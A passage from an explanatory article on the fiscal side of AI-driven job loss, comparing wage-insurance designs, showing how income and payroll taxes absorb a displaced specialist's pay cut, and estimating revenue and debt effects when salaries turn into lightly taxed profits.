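A cap saves money by cutting payments to the people with the largest losses. The program in the last row instead has a deductible, so workers bear the first 20% drop in pay. It costs less than half as much as the uncapped program but still pays the specialist 60% as much. It also excludes people who take small pay cuts in ordinary job changes. But someone whose pay falls from $40,000 to $32,000 would get nothing, even though losing $8,000 could be much harder for them than for a specialist. A lower deductible for people on modest pay would solve this at some extra cost.

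The length of the payments matters just as much:

annual cost = new claimants each year × years of payments × average annual payment

If one million people joined each year and received $30,000 a year for two years, the program would eventually cost $60 billion a year. Paying them for ten years instead would eventually cost $300 billion a year and cover 36% of the example specialist's loss. The government would recover some of this through income tax, and wage insurance might also reduce spending on unemployment benefits. Cheaper plans mostly save money by limiting the size and duration of payments, so they cover little of the specialist's loss.

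### What the income tax already absorbs

A specialist who earns less also pays less tax, without having to prove a layoff or show that AI caused the loss. The table applies 2026 federal rates to the example specialist, assumed to be an unmarried employee who takes the standard deduction.

| | Old job | New job | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $240,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Federal income tax | $48,100 | $17,600 | $30,500 |
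| Employee's payroll taxes | $15,300 | $9,200 | $6,100 |
| Take-home pay | $176,600 | $93,200 | $83,400 |

The income tax absorbs about 25% of the loss, or $365,000 by age 67. Payroll taxes bring this to 31%, or about $437,000, although paying less Social Security tax can mean a smaller pension. State income taxes would absorb more in many places. This is several times what two years of uncapped wage insurance would provide, and the consultant's income tax would fall too.

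Even so, the specialist's take-home pay drops by 47%, almost the same percentage as the salary. The tax bill falls by a large amount mainly because it was large to begin with. Under a flat tax at the specialist's old average rate of 20%, it would still have fallen by about $24,000. Higher tax rates on higher incomes account for only the remaining $6,500.

The shares covered by tax and wage insurance also can't simply be added together. A taxable payment of $60,000 a year would raise the specialist's income tax by about $14,400, leaving them roughly $45,600 better off before any payroll or state taxes.

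### When the tax base shrinks too

When the specialist stops paying $36,600 in tax, the government has that much less to help displaced workers. It would recover some of the money if the employer's savings became profit, but it taxes profits more lightly than high salaries.

Dynan and colleagues estimate the difference. They use a tax rate of about 10% on ordinary returns from new investment. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combine a 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on investors' gains:

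combined rate = 1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28%

They assume that half of AI's capital income falls into each category, which gives an average tax rate of 19%, and lower this to 15% to allow for tax evasion. The average rate for households in the top fifth of incomes is 25.9%. If the whole $120,000 became profit taxed at 15%, the government would collect $18,000, about half of the tax it had lost from the specialist. For one million specialists, the shortfall would be $18.6 billion a year.

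Economic growth could still improve public finances. The official projection has federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% over 30 years. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, but all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt still rises in that scenario, but it ends up lower than the official projection by 49% of GDP. If high-paid workers shared the gains, debt would be lower than the projection by 94% of GDP, which would put it below its starting level.

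These estimates leave out new aid for displaced workers and the revenue lost when income moves from existing salaries to profits, which are taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues omit the lost revenue partly because displaced workers might mostly have low wages and pay little tax. If AI displaces specialists instead, the loss will be larger. The projected savings also assume that much government spending will grow more slowly than the economy, which Congress may not accept.

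AI could also strain a program funded by workers' contributions, by increasing claims while reducing the number of people paying in. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that many freelancers already neither contribute to social insurance nor qualify for it. Because employers' contributions are capped, companies with many layoffs may not pay the full cost of those layoffs.

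If the 170 million people in the labor force funded the $30 billion program equally, each would pay about $176 a year. If the number of claimants grew to ten million and another ten million people stopped working, each remaining contributor would owe $1,875 a year. Nearly all of the increase would come from the additional claims. That sum would take a larger share of contributors' income if AI also reduced their pay.

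Higher taxes on capital could make up some of the difference, particularly if profits were growing quickly. But Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes would discourage investment, and that companies and investors could move some of their capital abroad unless other countries raised theirs too.
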